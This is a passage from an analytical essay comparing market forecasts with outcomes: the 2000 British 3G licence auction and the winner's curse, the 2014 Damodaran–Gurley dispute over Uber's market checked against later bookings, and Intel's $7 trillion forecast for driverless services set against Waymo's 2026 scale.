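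The effect is weaker when several licences are on sale. In Britain 13 companies bid for five licences, so roughly the sixth-highest estimate set the price. With 13 estimates in the invented example, that would be about £3.3 billion, only 10% too much. But analysts' valuations of 3G licences fell by about 90% within a year, so most of the bidders, including the losers, must have made a similar error. NTL stopped bidding within 1% of the lowest winning price and Telefónica within 10%, which also suggests that the winners were not unusually optimistic.

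Studies of share prices disagree about whether the winning bidders overpaid. Cable, Henley and Holland (2002), in *Pot of gold or winner's curse*, found no systematic evidence of a winner's curse in the British auction and no lasting fall in the winners' shares as a group. Mackley (2008) compared countries that held auctions with countries that awarded licences in other ways, and found evidence of a winner's curse, at least in the short term. Both studies measure whether companies paid more than investors thought the licences were worth at the time. If investors were as optimistic as the bidders, share prices would not have reflected the mistake until later.

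### The fear of exclusion

An existing operator could also have a reason to pay more than it expected to earn from 3G. Customers might leave a company that had no 3G licence, even for ordinary calls. Peter Cramton, an auction specialist who wrote an appendix to the National Audit Office's report and had advised One2One in the auction, set out the difference:

existing operator's limit = value of 3G + existing business lost without a licence

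newcomer's limit = value of 3G − cost of building a network

If 3G is worth £2 billion to an operator that would lose £3 billion of its existing business without it, the operator should pay up to £5 billion for a licence. At a price of £4 billion, it would lose £2 billion by buying, which is less than the £3 billion it would lose without a licence. Myers, who wrote a 2023 book on spectrum auctions, thinks some operators may have been willing to bid up to the full value of their mobile business. This is plausible because France Telecom paid more than $40 billion for Orange soon after the auction, while Orange's licence had cost about $6 billion. In the eight western European auctions with open, rising bids, only one of 30 bids by existing operators failed to win a licence.

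Binmore and Klemperer reply that fear cannot have set the price, because the last bidder to drop out set it, and that bidder was a newcomer with no mobile business in Britain to protect. This is a good argument for licences C, D and E, whose price depended on when NTL gave up. But NTL was not a complete outsider, since it had cable networks covering a third of British households and supplied transmitters to the mobile operators. Many bidders also told the National Audit Office that a British licence was important to becoming one of the few operators that would survive across Europe, so newcomers too may have feared exclusion from a larger market.

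The reply does not apply to licence B, for which BT and Vodafone competed. Vodafone won it, paying nearly £2 billion more than BT paid for a smaller licence. Börgers and Dustmann found in *Strange Bids* that the extra value some companies placed on a large licence over a small one seemed to change dramatically during the auction for no obvious reason. BT's bidding was the most puzzling, and BT said afterwards that it had deliberately pushed up Vodafone's price. Klemperer suggests that BT wanted to weaken Vodafone for later auctions and to avoid appearing to have made the worse deal.

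### Revenue expectations and the stock-market boom

High revenue forecasts are the most obvious explanation for the bids, but there is little direct evidence of such forecasts because the companies kept their business plans secret. Rothschild had at first found that many companies doubted there was demand for mobile data. By the time of the auction, several of the losing bidders had funding to bid up to £2 billion, and one winner later claimed to have predicted the final price to within 10%.

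Small changes in a revenue forecast could also have large effects on a bid, because a licence is worth the difference between expected revenue and expected costs, both of which were large. If an operator expects £20 billion of revenue and £16 billion of costs, the licence is worth £4 billion to it. Cutting the revenue forecast by 10% halves that value, and cutting it by 20% reduces it to zero.

The British fees amounted to £560 for every mobile phone in use in 2001. Spread over 20 years at a real interest rate of 6%, that is about £4 (€7) a month per phone, before the cost of any network. In 2010 the average subscriber in the European Union was still paying less than half that amount for data other than messages, so the fees would have been higher than this spending even if spread over twice as many phones. The comparison is rough, since the licences had eleven more years to run and also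 covered calls, but it shows how much growth the winners needed.

High share prices probably raised the bids further. Telecommunications shares were at an all-time peak during the auction, which made capital look cheap and gave the existing operators a higher share price to defend. One2One and Orange had delayed the auction with a legal challenge, and the National Audit Office thought the delay had probably raised licence prices by billions of pounds. European telecommunications shares fell by more than a third before the Swiss auction in December.

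In November 2000 the same British agency sold licences for fixed wireless broadband in an auction of similar design. Press comment had suggested it would raise £1 billion, but it raised £38 million, and 26 of the 42 licences went unsold. Market sentiment had changed, but bidders also had no existing business to defend and were worried about rival technologies. The low result is therefore consistent with both the boom and the fear of exclusion as explanations for the 3G prices.

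### Debt, write-downs and late networks

The debts of the main European mobile groups roughly doubled or tripled during 2000. BT owed £27.9 billion by March 2001. Licences in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands accounted for £9.4 billion of this, and stakes in other companies for most of the rest. In May 2001 BT announced its first annual loss, £1 billion, mainly because it had reduced the book value of its German subsidiary by £3 billion. Its chief executive, Peter Bonfield, later said that the industry had "spent £10 billion too much". The Finnish operator Sonera returned its Norwegian 3G licence to the government without compensation in 2001.

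Credit-rating agencies downgraded nearly all telecommunications companies, including those without 3G licences, and blamed acquisitions and tougher competition as well as licence fees. Vodafone, which had bought licences in almost all its markets, halved its net debt over the year by selling businesses, mainly Orange.

Most winners in the British auction planned to open their networks in 2002. The newcomer, by then controlled by the Hong Kong group Hutchison Whampoa and trading as Three, opened first, on 3 March 2003, about a year later than it had expected. In 2001 the National Audit Office had attributed the remaining obstacles mainly to unfinished handsets and base stations.

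### Did the fees harm investment?

Critics of the auctions said that operators would pass the fees on to customers or have too little money left for networks. Binmore and Klemperer answered that the fees were sunk costs, money already spent that no later decision could recover. If the government refunded a licence fee, they argued, the operator would have no reason to cut its prices, because the most profitable price would be the same. Likewise, a developer who inherits land does not sell houses more cheaply than one who bought it. An operator would also still gain from building a network that earned back its construction cost, whatever it had paid for the licence.

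The argument about prices has held up fairly well. Every bidder that spoke to the National Audit Office expected operators to offer affordable prices wherever they could earn a positive return before counting the licence fee, though the equipment maker Motorola thought the sums were too large to ignore. European revenue per subscriber later fell, which also shows that operators could not charge whatever they needed to recover their costs. Binmore and Klemperer worried more that regulators would accept the fees as a reason to permit higher charges.

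The argument that the fees would not reduce investment is weaker, because it assumes that operators can borrow for any profitable project. Cramton accepted that the fees were sunk costs in theory, but pointed out that lenders can take on only so much debt in a short time. High fees could therefore slow construction, especially for newcomers with no income from existing customers. Every bidder that answered the National Audit Office said that the proceeds had made financing significantly harder. One2One doubted that it could have borrowed £2.2 billion on such good terms without its parent, Deutsche Telekom.

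Four of the five winners, however, had arranged funding for their networks by 2001. Hutchison raised £3.6 billion, partly from its equipment suppliers. Vodafone and Hutchison said that the high price gave them a reason to build faster. This also contradicts the sunk-cost argument, which implies that the fees should neither slow nor speed up construction. The National Audit Office found no strong evidence of harm, but it reported in October 2001, before any British 3G network had opened. Its evidence shows that operators could still raise money, but not how much more they would have built without the fees.

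### The 4G auction of 2013

Britain's 2013 auction of spectrum for 4G, the next generation of mobile networks, raised £2.34 billion, about a tenth of the 3G total even before adjusting for inflation. The Treasury had counted on about £3.5 billion, so this time the official estimate was too high. City A.M.'s *Another sort of Dutch auction from wary mobile firms* described the chancellor's embarrassment at the shortfall.

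The trade magazine Comms Business attributed the lower price to several changes. Earlier auctions in France and Germany had given bidders a going rate, and operators had learned not to overpay. Total mobile revenue in Europe was now roughly flat, because growth in data revenue was only making up for falling revenue from older services. Vodafone had only 193,000 4G customers in Germany after 18 months, although customers could not buy a 4G phone for most of that time. There was also less competition. Seven companies bid and five won, and the only winner besides the four existing mobile operators was a BT subsidiary, which bought short-range spectrum poorly suited to a new national network. The operators still needed 4G to carry growing traffic, but they bid as if it would bring in little new revenue.

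## Three estimates of Uber's market

The people who argued about Uber's market in 2014 published their estimates and the arithmetic behind them, so readers can now see which assumptions failed. The bidders for 3G licences had kept their revenue forecasts secret.

Uber, founded in 2009, runs a phone app that matches passengers with drivers and keeps a share of each fare. In June 2014 investors including Fidelity and Wellington invested $1.2 billion at a valuation of $17 billion, when Uber's revenue was a few hundred million dollars a year. Over the next five years three estimates of its market drew wide attention. A finance professor put it at $100 billion, one of Uber's directors at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion, and Uber itself at $5.7 trillion.

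### Damodaran's taxi market

Aswath Damodaran valued Uber a few days after the deal, defining its market as the world's taxis and limousines. He put that market at about $100 billion a year. He used existing estimates of $20–25 billion for Tokyo, $14 billion for Britain and $11 billion for the United States, and added $50 billion for the rest of the world based on his own judgement. A reader of his blog doubted the existing estimates, arguing that London was unlikely to spend more on taxis than the whole United States.

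He assumed that the market would grow by 6% a year, compared with 2–3% in the countries he had data for, partly because Uber and its rivals would attract new riders. That took it to $183 billion in 2024. (Ten years of 6% growth actually gives $179 billion, which fits his revenue figure better.) Uber would win 10% of the market and keep 20% of each fare:

$179 billion × 10% × 20% ≈ $3.6 billion of revenue in 2024

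Damodaran thought both percentages were generous. City regulations protected the taxi companies, and competitors such as Lyft might force Uber to cut its take rate to 10–15% or less.

To value the company from its revenue, he assumed an operating margin of 40%, which would put Uber among the most profitable technology companies and give it about $1.4 billion of operating profit in 2024. He also assumed that Uber would have to invest only $1 for every $5 of additional revenue. He discounted its future cash flows at 12% a year at first and about 8% later, and allowed a 10% chance that the company would fail and be worth nothing. His estimate was $5.9 billion, about a third of the value implied by the price investors had paid.

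He also worked out what would justify their price. The taxi market would have to be three times as large as he thought, or Uber's share of it would have to be 20% or more. If Uber kept less than 20% of each fare, even a $300 billion market would not be enough. Success with taxis could also justify the price by letting Uber enter other businesses later. Damodaran treated this as an option, a chance to invest that Uber could take or ignore once it knew more. For the option to be worth the missing $11 billion, the new markets would have to be at least four times the size of the taxi market, which he considered possible but not probable.

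### Gurley's reply

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who had invested early in Uber and sat on its board, replied in July on his blog, Above the Crowd. He began with AT&T's forecast of 900,000 cellular subscribers, which he blamed on McKinsey more confidently than the evidence allows. One old forecast that was far too low is weak evidence about a new one, but Gurley also made an argument specific to taxis.

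He argued that past spending on taxis reflected a market that regulation had kept small. New York had 11,787 licensed taxis in 1937 and 13,605 in 2014. In some cities a licence sold for more than $1 million, which he took as a sign that taxis were too few and fares too high. Uber had no such limit on the number of cars. As more people used it in a city, pick-up times fell and drivers spent less time waiting between passengers. Uber could then cut fares without cutting drivers' hourly earnings, and lower fares brought in more passengers. People were also using Uber in suburbs where they could not have hailed a taxi, and in place of a rental car on business trips.

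Gurley's best evidence came from San Francisco. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that people there had spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines when the company started, and that Uber alone now took in "a very healthy multiple" of that. Damodaran pointed out to a reader that Kalanick's figures were gross bookings, of which Uber kept about a fifth. This doesn't weaken the comparison, because the taxi figure also measures what passengers paid. Gurley concluded that the market for rides was three to six times as large as the old taxi market.

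Gurley then added car ownership. The American Automobile Association put the cost of owning a car at about $9,000 a year. He reduced this to $6,000 and multiplied it by the world's billion cars, which gave $6 trillion. He assumed that services like Uber would take 2.5% to 12.5% of that.

Damodaran's 10% of $100 billion had implied $10 billion of bookings. Gurley set out to show that Uber's opportunity could be 25 times as large, or $250 billion, and calculated the market share that this would take:

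| Case | Market for rides | Taken from car ownership | Total | Share Uber needs for $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $300 billion | $150 billion | $450 billion | 56% |
| The one Gurley thought more likely | $600 billion | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion | 21% |
| Highest | $600 billion | $750 billion | $1.35 trillion | 19% |

Gurley therefore started from the factor of 25. In his middle case, the market is 12 times as large as Damodaran's and Uber's share is about twice as large. In his lowest case, the market is 4.5 times as large, so the share has to be 5.6 times as large, or 56%. Gurley thought even that share was reasonable, because one company tends to dominate when a service improves as more people use it.

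The factor also depends on the year. Gurley compared his figure with 10% of the taxi market in 2014, but Damodaran had forecast about $18 billion of bookings for 2024. Gurley's $250 billion is about 14 times that forecast. He did not say when Uber might reach $250 billion.

### Possible, plausible and probable

Damodaran (2014), in *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, praised Gurley's reply and acknowledged that Gurley knew far more about Uber and had money at stake. But Damodaran thought directors find it hard not to believe the best about their own company, and he kept his estimate.

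He sorted Uber's markets by how likely they were. Taxi passengers were a probable market, because Uber was more convenient than a taxi and sometimes cheaper. Suburban families and users of public transport were plausible markets but had less reason to switch. Buses and trains would remain cheaper than Uber, and an Uber driver could not do everything a parent does when driving a child to school. Car owners were only a possible market. He valued Uber's chance of replacing cars at $2–3 billion, and thought Gurley also saw it as a possibility but attached a higher value to it.

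The two men interpreted the same evidence on young people differently. Gurley cited a figure from the car-shopping company Edmunds that car ownership among Americans aged 18 to 34 had fallen by 30% in recent years. Damodaran noted that many young people were also moving back in with their parents, and suspected that student debt and a poor job market explained both trends.

They also disagreed about market share. Damodaran argued that short pick-up times in New York help a company there but not in Miami. Different companies could win different cities, in which case Uber would not have a dominant share of the world market.

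### Uber's own estimate in 2019

In the prospectus for its 2019 share sale, Uber estimated that people in 175 countries travelled 11.9 trillion miles a year by passenger vehicle and public transport, a total addressable market it valued at $5.7 trillion. It also said that, in the countries where it already operated, it served less than 1% of the miles people travelled on trips of under 30 miles.

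Dividing the dollars by the miles gives a price of 48 cents a mile. That is an average over private cars, buses and trains, and it is far below the fare for a ride with a hired driver.

### What customers paid and what Uber kept

Uber's gross bookings were $162.8 billion in 2024 and $193.5 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 they were $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), an automated summary of Uber's filing. Almost half of that quarter's bookings came from delivering meals and groceries. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

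| | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 83 | about 97 | about 29 |
| Delivery | 75 | about 91 | about 29 |
| Freight | 5 | about 5 | under 2 |
| All gross bookings | 162.8 | 193.5 | 59.8 |
| Revenue | 44 | 52 | 14.8 |

Szumski (2026) reported in *Uber Earnings*, written for the investment research firm Morningstar, that delivery grew by 22% in that quarter and rides by 18%, which brought delivery within $1 billion of rides.

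Neither 2014 estimate included delivery. Gurley said he had left out logistics. In Damodaran's terms, delivery was one of the options open to Uber after it succeeded with taxis, and it turned out to be a success. Counting delivery in the outcome would make Gurley's estimate look more accurate than it was and Damodaran's less accurate, so only rides should count when checking them.

Uber's revenue figures also need correcting. Until 2022, Uber treated itself as an agent for its drivers in Britain and counted only its share of the fare as revenue. After legal rulings there, it began to act as the seller of the ride. On a £10 fare with £7.50 for the driver, revenue rose from £2.50 to £10, but the driver's £7.50 became a cost, so Uber's profit on the ride did not change.

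Uber reversed part of this in January 2026, when it went back to acting as an agent outside London. The reversal gives an idea of how much the earlier change had added. Uber expected its take rate on rides to fall by about 3.5 percentage points (*Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks*, 2026). Its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) put the actual effect at about 4 points, or $1.1 billion of revenue in one quarter. This is why revenue grew by only 11% that quarter while bookings grew by 22%.

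### Checking the 2014 estimates

Damodaran's forecast was for 2024, when Uber reported about $25 billion of revenue from rides. Lowering that year's take rate by 3.5 percentage points removes roughly $3 billion and leaves about $22 billion. That figure still includes the London rides, so it is somewhat too high for the comparison.

| Rides only, 2024 | Forecast | Reported | Forecast ÷ reported | Without the British change | Forecast ÷ adjusted |
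|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross bookings | $18 billion | $83 billion | 0.22 | $83 billion | 0.22 |
| Take rate | 20% | 30% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.75 |
| Revenue | $3.6 billion | $25 billion | 0.14 | $22 billion | 0.16 |

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of six or seven. Most of the error was in bookings, which were more than four times the forecast. The take rate was also higher than forecast, although Damodaran had worried that 20% was too high. In the 3G forecast the largest errors cancelled out, but here the forecasts of bookings and the take rate were both too low, so the errors multiplied.

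Uber spends some of its higher take rate on insurance, which it pays for on many of its rides, and it has passed on some recent insurance savings to American riders as lower fares. Damodaran's assumed profit margin has therefore been more accurate as a share of bookings than as a share of revenue. He assumed a margin of 40% of revenue at a take rate of 20%, which is 8% of bookings. In the second quarter of 2026, Uber's rides business earned 7.6% of bookings before the company's central costs. Reaching that margin took longer than he had assumed and cost investors far more money.

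Bookings also passed the level he had said would justify the $17 billion price. With a 10% share of a taxi market three times as large, growing at 6%, Uber would have had about $54 billion of bookings in 2024. With a 20% share of the smaller market, his other way of justifying the price, it would have had $36 billion.

In June 2025 the Uber shares held by outsiders were worth $187.6 billion, according to Uber's *2025 Annual Report*. Discounted over eleven years at Damodaran's starting rate of 12%, that gives a 2014 value of about $54 billion. The investors of 2014 own only part of those shares, since Uber sold many more in the meantime, and their value includes the delivery business. Even so, $17 billion doesn't look like an excessive price.

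Gurley gave no date for reaching his estimate, so it can't be judged wrong. Rides brought in about $97 billion in 2025, or 39% of his $250 billion. At the current growth rate of 18% a year, they would reach $250 billion in about 2031, and at half that rate in about 2036. If his figure was in 2014 dollars, inflation has raised the target to roughly $340 billion. The 2024 outcome was about 4.6 times Damodaran's forecast and a third of Gurley's figure, so it was proportionally a little closer to Gurley's.

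### How far the market grew beyond taxis

Uber's rides in 2024 cost passengers more than four-fifths of what Damodaran thought the whole world had spent on taxis and limousines in 2014. This alone doesn't show how much the market grew, because Uber could have reached $83 billion with a small share of a huge market or with a large share of a modest one:

| Uber's share of the world market in 2024 | Size of the market | Growth per year since 2014 |
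|---|---|---|
| 10% | $830 billion | 24% |
| 20% | $415 billion | 15% |
| 30% | $277 billion | 11% |
| 45% | $184 billion | 6% |

If the market had grown 6% a year, as Damodaran assumed, Uber would have 45% of the world's taxi, limousine and ride-hailing trips by value. That is hard to believe, because Uber does not operate in China, Russia or Southeast Asia. The market must have grown faster than that, and Uber probably has more than 10% of it. If Uber's share in 2025 was between 16% and 32%, the market was within Gurley's range of three to six times the size of the old one.

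Uber's figures on where people ride also support Gurley. Its 20 largest American cities bring in only 30% of its American bookings, including delivery. The rest comes from smaller cities, suburbs and rural areas, many of which had few taxis. In the second quarter of 2026, rides in suburban and sparsely populated markets grew about one and a half times as fast as in denser ones. Worldwide, trips to and from airports make up 15% of ride bookings, or nearly $15 billion a year, which is more than Damodaran's estimate for all taxi rides in the United States.

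Damodaran had allowed for some new riders but gave them far too little weight. When a reader wrote that he had never used taxis before and now spent about $50 a week on Uber, Damodaran replied that this was why he had assumed 6% growth rather than the historical rate of about 3%.

### Car ownership

The other part of Gurley's market, people using ride-hailing in place of their own cars, has not appeared. The world has several hundred million more cars than the billion he counted. In the United States, the share of households without a car was about 9% in 2014 and has stayed between 8% and 9% since. Ride-hailing could still have slowed the growth in the number of cars. Gurley expected families to give up a second or third car first, and a family that did so would still count as owning a car.

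Customers' spending on Uber is better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber had 215 million monthly users, who made 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries. The average user therefore made about 19 trips in the quarter, or one and a half a week, and spent about $280, a rate of roughly $1,100 a year. Gurley put the cost of a car at $6,000 a year. At the average of about $14.60 a trip, that would buy 410 trips, or eight a week.

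A small group of heavy users may well have sold their cars, which an average would not show. But even if everyone who rides with Uber were replacing a car, its ride bookings in 2025 would be only 1.6% of Gurley's $6 trillion. He had assumed that Uber and similar services would take at least 2.5%, in addition to the larger market for ordinary rides. Damodaran's description of replacing car ownership as a distant possibility was closer to what happened.

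### Subsidies and fares

Investors subsidized Uber's fares, and the low prices helped it grow. The 2014 estimates perhaps should be compared with the smaller market that would exist if passengers paid the full cost of their rides.

Uber's losses give a rough idea of the size of the subsidy. In 2018, the year before the share sale, it had an operating loss of about $3 billion on gross bookings of about $50 billion. To break even, it would have needed customers to pay about 6% more on average without travelling less. In the second and third quarters of 2026, it had operating profits of 3.3% and 2.3% of bookings. Its operating result therefore improved by less than a tenth of bookings between 2018 and 2026.

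That is an average, and the subsidy could have been much larger in a city where Uber was fighting a rival, offset by profits elsewhere. The loss also includes research and other costs unrelated to fares. Still, an average subsidy of this size could not explain bookings more than four times as high as Damodaran's forecast.

American fares rose sharply in 2021. Uber was cutting discounts at the time, but drivers were also scarce after the pandemic, so the subsidy cuts weren't the only cause. Customers did not leave in large numbers. At constant exchange rates, Uber's gross bookings grew by at least 20% every year from 2021 to 2025. Delivery contributed much of that growth, and the recovery from the pandemic boosted the first two years.

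Fares have since fallen in some places. Uber reported that in the American markets where its prices fell most in the second quarter of 2026, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, trips grew much faster than in the rest of the country. This fits Gurley's claim that demand for rides is highly sensitive to price. But both areas hosted football World Cup matches late in that quarter, and both have competitors' driverless taxis, which attract new riders to ride-hailing and push down fares. Even where lower fares lead to more trips, they raise bookings only if the elasticity of demand is above 1.

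Some of the apparent rise in prices comes from changes in what people buy. An average trip in Uber's luxury service, Black, costs more than 15 times as much as a motorcycle ride, and deliveries cost several times as much as rides. When Black trips and deliveries grow fastest, the average transaction costs more even if no price has changed.

### Where Uber withdrew

Damodaran predicted that different companies would win in different places, and this happened across whole regions. Uber gave up its Chinese business to its rival Didi in 2016, merged its Russian one into a company controlled by Yandex, and sold its Southeast Asian one to Grab in 2018, each time receiving shares in the buyer or the merged company. Gurley had argued that travellers who already had the app would help Uber win each new city, but in these regions that advantage was too weak against local companies willing to lose as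 much money as Uber was.

The withdrawals also reduced Uber's estimate of its market. The $5.7 trillion figure in the prospectus excluded the countries Uber had handed to such partners, so it covered 175 countries rather than the whole world.

Elsewhere Uber was waiting for the law to change. In 2019 it named six countries where regulation had kept it from growing, including Argentina, Germany, Japan and Spain. In August 2026 it named those four as its standout markets abroad. The regulation was adoption friction of the kind Damodaran had described, but it only delayed the revenue. Uber now operates in more than 70 countries.

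### Why the narrow estimate was too low and the broad one uninformative

Damodaran measured what people spent on taxis when cities limited the number of taxis and, in most of America, riders could not tell when one would arrive. That spending was a poor guide to what they would spend on a service with more cars and shorter waits. He also assumed that Uber would be one competitor among many and that competition would reduce its commission. Each assumption was reasonable by itself, but all of them lowered his estimate.

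His estimate was still more useful to an investor because it included a date, a market share and a price, and he showed how much each would have to change to alter the result. Anyone who believed Gurley's evidence from San Francisco could put a larger market into the same formula and reach a value above $17 billion.

Uber's $5.7 trillion estimate can't be used to predict its ride bookings. These were about $41.5 billion in 2018, or 0.7% of the estimate, and have since risen to 1.7%. The estimate would have been equally consistent with bookings that stayed flat or grew tenfold. The 2018 bookings and their growth up to then would have been a better guide.

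Uber's share of miles has probably risen less than its share of dollars. Its ride bookings were 2.3 times as high in 2025 as in 2018. If it had less than 1% of short-trip miles in its countries in 2018, it would have less than about 2.4% now, assuming that people travelled as much and paid the same price per mile. Higher fares would make the share smaller. Uber would serve about 0.5% of all 11.9 trillion miles if its riders paid an average of $1.50 a mile. At the largest airports, where Uber can count the travellers, it estimates that 10% use it to get to or from their flights, and 20% to 40% do in cities such as Rio de Janeiro and New York. Uber's share is therefore high for some kinds of trip and close to zero for most of the travel in the $5.7 trillion market.

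The main obstacle is price. At 48 cents a mile, a car carrying passengers nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take in $12 an hour, which would have to cover the car, fuel, insurance, Uber's share and the driver's pay. Few people in rich countries would drive for what was left, so with human drivers Uber can't compete for most of the miles it counted. Kalanick was already arguing in 2014 that a ride would become cheaper than owning a car once there was no driver to pay.

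## Forecasts of a trillion-dollar market for self-driving cars

In June 2017 the chipmaker Intel forecast that services using driverless vehicles would bring in $7 trillion a year by 2050, more than the combined economies of Japan and Brazil at the time. The forecast's first milestone is not until 2035. In late 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, earns at most about $1.5 billion a year. Several forecasts with earlier dates have already failed.

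### How Intel's forecast reached $7 trillion

Intel hired the research firm Strategy Analytics to "validate the hypothesis" that such a market was coming. Intel had a financial interest in the answer because it was then buying Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, for about $15 billion.

*Accelerating the Future* (Lanctot, 2017) started from the firm's own sales forecast, in which fully driverless vehicles would begin to spread around the world in 2035 and make up nearly half of all vehicles sold in 2050. "Fully driverless" meant level 5 on the scale used by SAE, an engineering society, meaning a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere. Waymo's cars are level 4 because they drive themselves only in areas the company has prepared, so on a strict reading no vehicle covered by the forecast is in service yet.

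From sales, the firm estimated how many driverless vehicles would be on the road and what they would be used for. Ride-hailing revenue then came from a calculation of this form:

revenue = vehicles in service × fares per vehicle × average fare

Lanctot gives no values for the three factors, so if the total is wrong in 2050, readers won't be able to tell which factor caused the error.

| Part of the forecast for 2050 | Revenue | Share |
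|---|---|---|
| Consumers' use of driverless transport services | $3.7 trillion | 54% |
| Long-haul trucking | $2.6 trillion | 38% |
| Parcel delivery, company fleets and other business use | about $0.4 trillion | 5% |
| New uses, such as mobile clinics and restaurants | $0.2 trillion | 3% |
| Total | $6.9 trillion | 100% |

The trucking forecast is a top-down estimate. Lanctot put the world market for freight and other transport services at $3–4 trillion and gave driverless trucks about half of long-haul trucking in 2050. That half was worth $2.6 trillion, which implies a total of $5.2 trillion. Reaching that total takes growth of only about 1% a year, so the forecast depends far more on the 50% share than on market growth. Lanctot expected truck owners to earn more per load, but drivers' pay is a large part of the cost of trucking, and competing owners would probably pass on some of the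 saving. If freight rates fell by a quarter and the number of loads stayed the same, the trucking forecast would fall by $650 billion.

Intel's consumer figure equals the yearly cost of about 420 million cars, using Lanctot's figure of $8,800 a year for the average German owner. It is also 62% of Gurley's $6 trillion estimate of world spending on cars, of which he had expected ride-hailing to take at most 12.5%. That spending will be larger by 2050, but the gap between the two assumptions is still very wide.

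All of the $7 trillion is revenue from services. It excludes sales of vehicles and of the technology inside them, which is the part Intel hoped to sell. Lanctot counted other benefits separately:

- 585,000 lives saved between 2035 and 2045
- $234 billion less spent on accidents over the same decade, which is about 1% of the yearly cost for ten years
- 250 million hours a year saved in traffic, or five hours each for a million drivers in each of 50 cities

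Most of the $7 trillion would not be new spending, since it replaces what people and companies already pay for cars, taxis and freight.

Intel's press release (2017) has the market growing 15% a year, from $800 billion in 2035 to $7 trillion in 2050. Lanctot's text, however, gives $800 billion as the *cumulative* revenue from 2030 to 2035. If revenue grew by 50% to 100% a year over those six years, 2035 alone would account for roughly $300–400 billion. Lanctot also called it extremely challenging to project adoption and prices decades ahead, and offered the figures as one scenario. The press release omitted this caution, and its headline began "Intel Predicts".

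### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, which is majority-owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024 (Waymo, *Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in an interview that the number would pass one million by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

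The weekly number reached 500,000 in late March. On 17 November a spokesperson still described it as "over half a million". The forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) estimates that the real figure is between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo's cars were driving 6 million miles a week by late November, about 50% more than in the second quarter. It considers it highly unlikely that the number will reach one million by the end of the year.

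Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November, the number covered by two recalls (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim goal is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean nearly doubling the fleet in about six weeks.

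Alphabet does not publish Waymo's revenue. It reports Waymo together with several smaller businesses in a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion (Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo's annualised revenue is therefore at most about $1.5 billion. It may be well below that, since half a million rides a week at an assumed $20 each would bring in about $520 million a year.

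Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, at least 84 times its annualised revenue. Outside investors led the round, but Bloomberg reported that Alphabet supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion raised, so the valuation is weaker evidence of outside investors' views than the size of the round suggests.

The main Chinese operators are Baidu, whose Apollo Go service reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and the smaller companies Pony.ai and WeRide. Their fares are much lower than Waymo's, so they account for a larger share of the world's robotaxi rides than of its robotaxi revenue. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its cars rely on cameras and lack the laser sensors that Waymo uses, which makes them cheaper. Tesla also wants private owners to rent out their idle cars as robotaxis,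 a business that Lanctot had included in the consumer part of the forecast.

### The growth needed by 2035

Nine years remain until 2035. The table shows the yearly growth needed from three possible starting points, for both readings of Intel's milestone.

| World revenue in 2026 | Growth needed for $800 billion | Growth needed for $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion (Waymo's rides at $20 each) | 126% a year | 106% a year |
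| $1.5 billion (the ceiling for Waymo) | 101% a year | 83% a year |
| $3 billion (twice that ceiling, to allow for other operators) | 86% a year | 70% a year |

In the middle row, revenue would have to double every year until 2035. Waymo's weekly rides did double between April 2025 and March 2026, but they have grown more slowly since. Growth also becomes harder to sustain as revenue rises. None of the companies that Mauboussin and Callahan studied sustained revenue growth of even 40% a year for ten years. An industry can grow faster than a single company because new companies join it, but $800 billion by 2035 still looks very unlikely.

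For investors who valued Waymo at $126 billion to earn 12% a year, Damodaran's starting rate for Uber, the company would have to be worth about $350 billion in 2035. Uber's shares in mid-2025 were worth about 3.6 times its revenue for that year. At the same ratio, Waymo would need revenue of about $97 billion, which is an eighth of Intel's $800 billion and as much as passengers paid for all of Uber's rides in 2025. Waymo's revenue would have to grow by 59% a year from the $1.5 billion ceiling, and faster if the company sold more shares along the way.

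### Forecasts with nearer dates

Intel's forecast allowed more time for the technology than most forecasts of the period. Lanctot mentioned, without endorsing them, a plan by General Motors (GM) and Lyft to put a driverless fleet on the road as early as 2018, and Lyft's prediction that driverless cars would provide most of its rides by 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. The GM and Lyft fleet, Lyft's shift to driverless rides and Tesla's robotaxis all missed these dates.

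GM's revenue forecast for 2030 has already failed. In October 2021 the company told investors that Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, could bring in $50 billion a year by then. Waymo's cars now make about 16 paid rides a day each. At that rate and $20 a ride, Cruise would have needed about 430,000 cars to reach $50 billion. Cruise had 950 cars when it recalled them all in November 2023.

The month before, a car driven by a person had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. GM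 had overestimated its own share and its willingness to keep paying, but those errors are weak evidence of how large the market will become.

Bank valuations of Waymo depended on forecasts too. Analysts at Morgan Stanley valued it at $175 billion in August 2018 and cut that to $105 billion in September 2019 because commercial service was taking longer than they had expected. At a 12% discount rate, a delay of four and a half years would by itself produce a 40% cut like this one, even if the final size of the market stayed the same.

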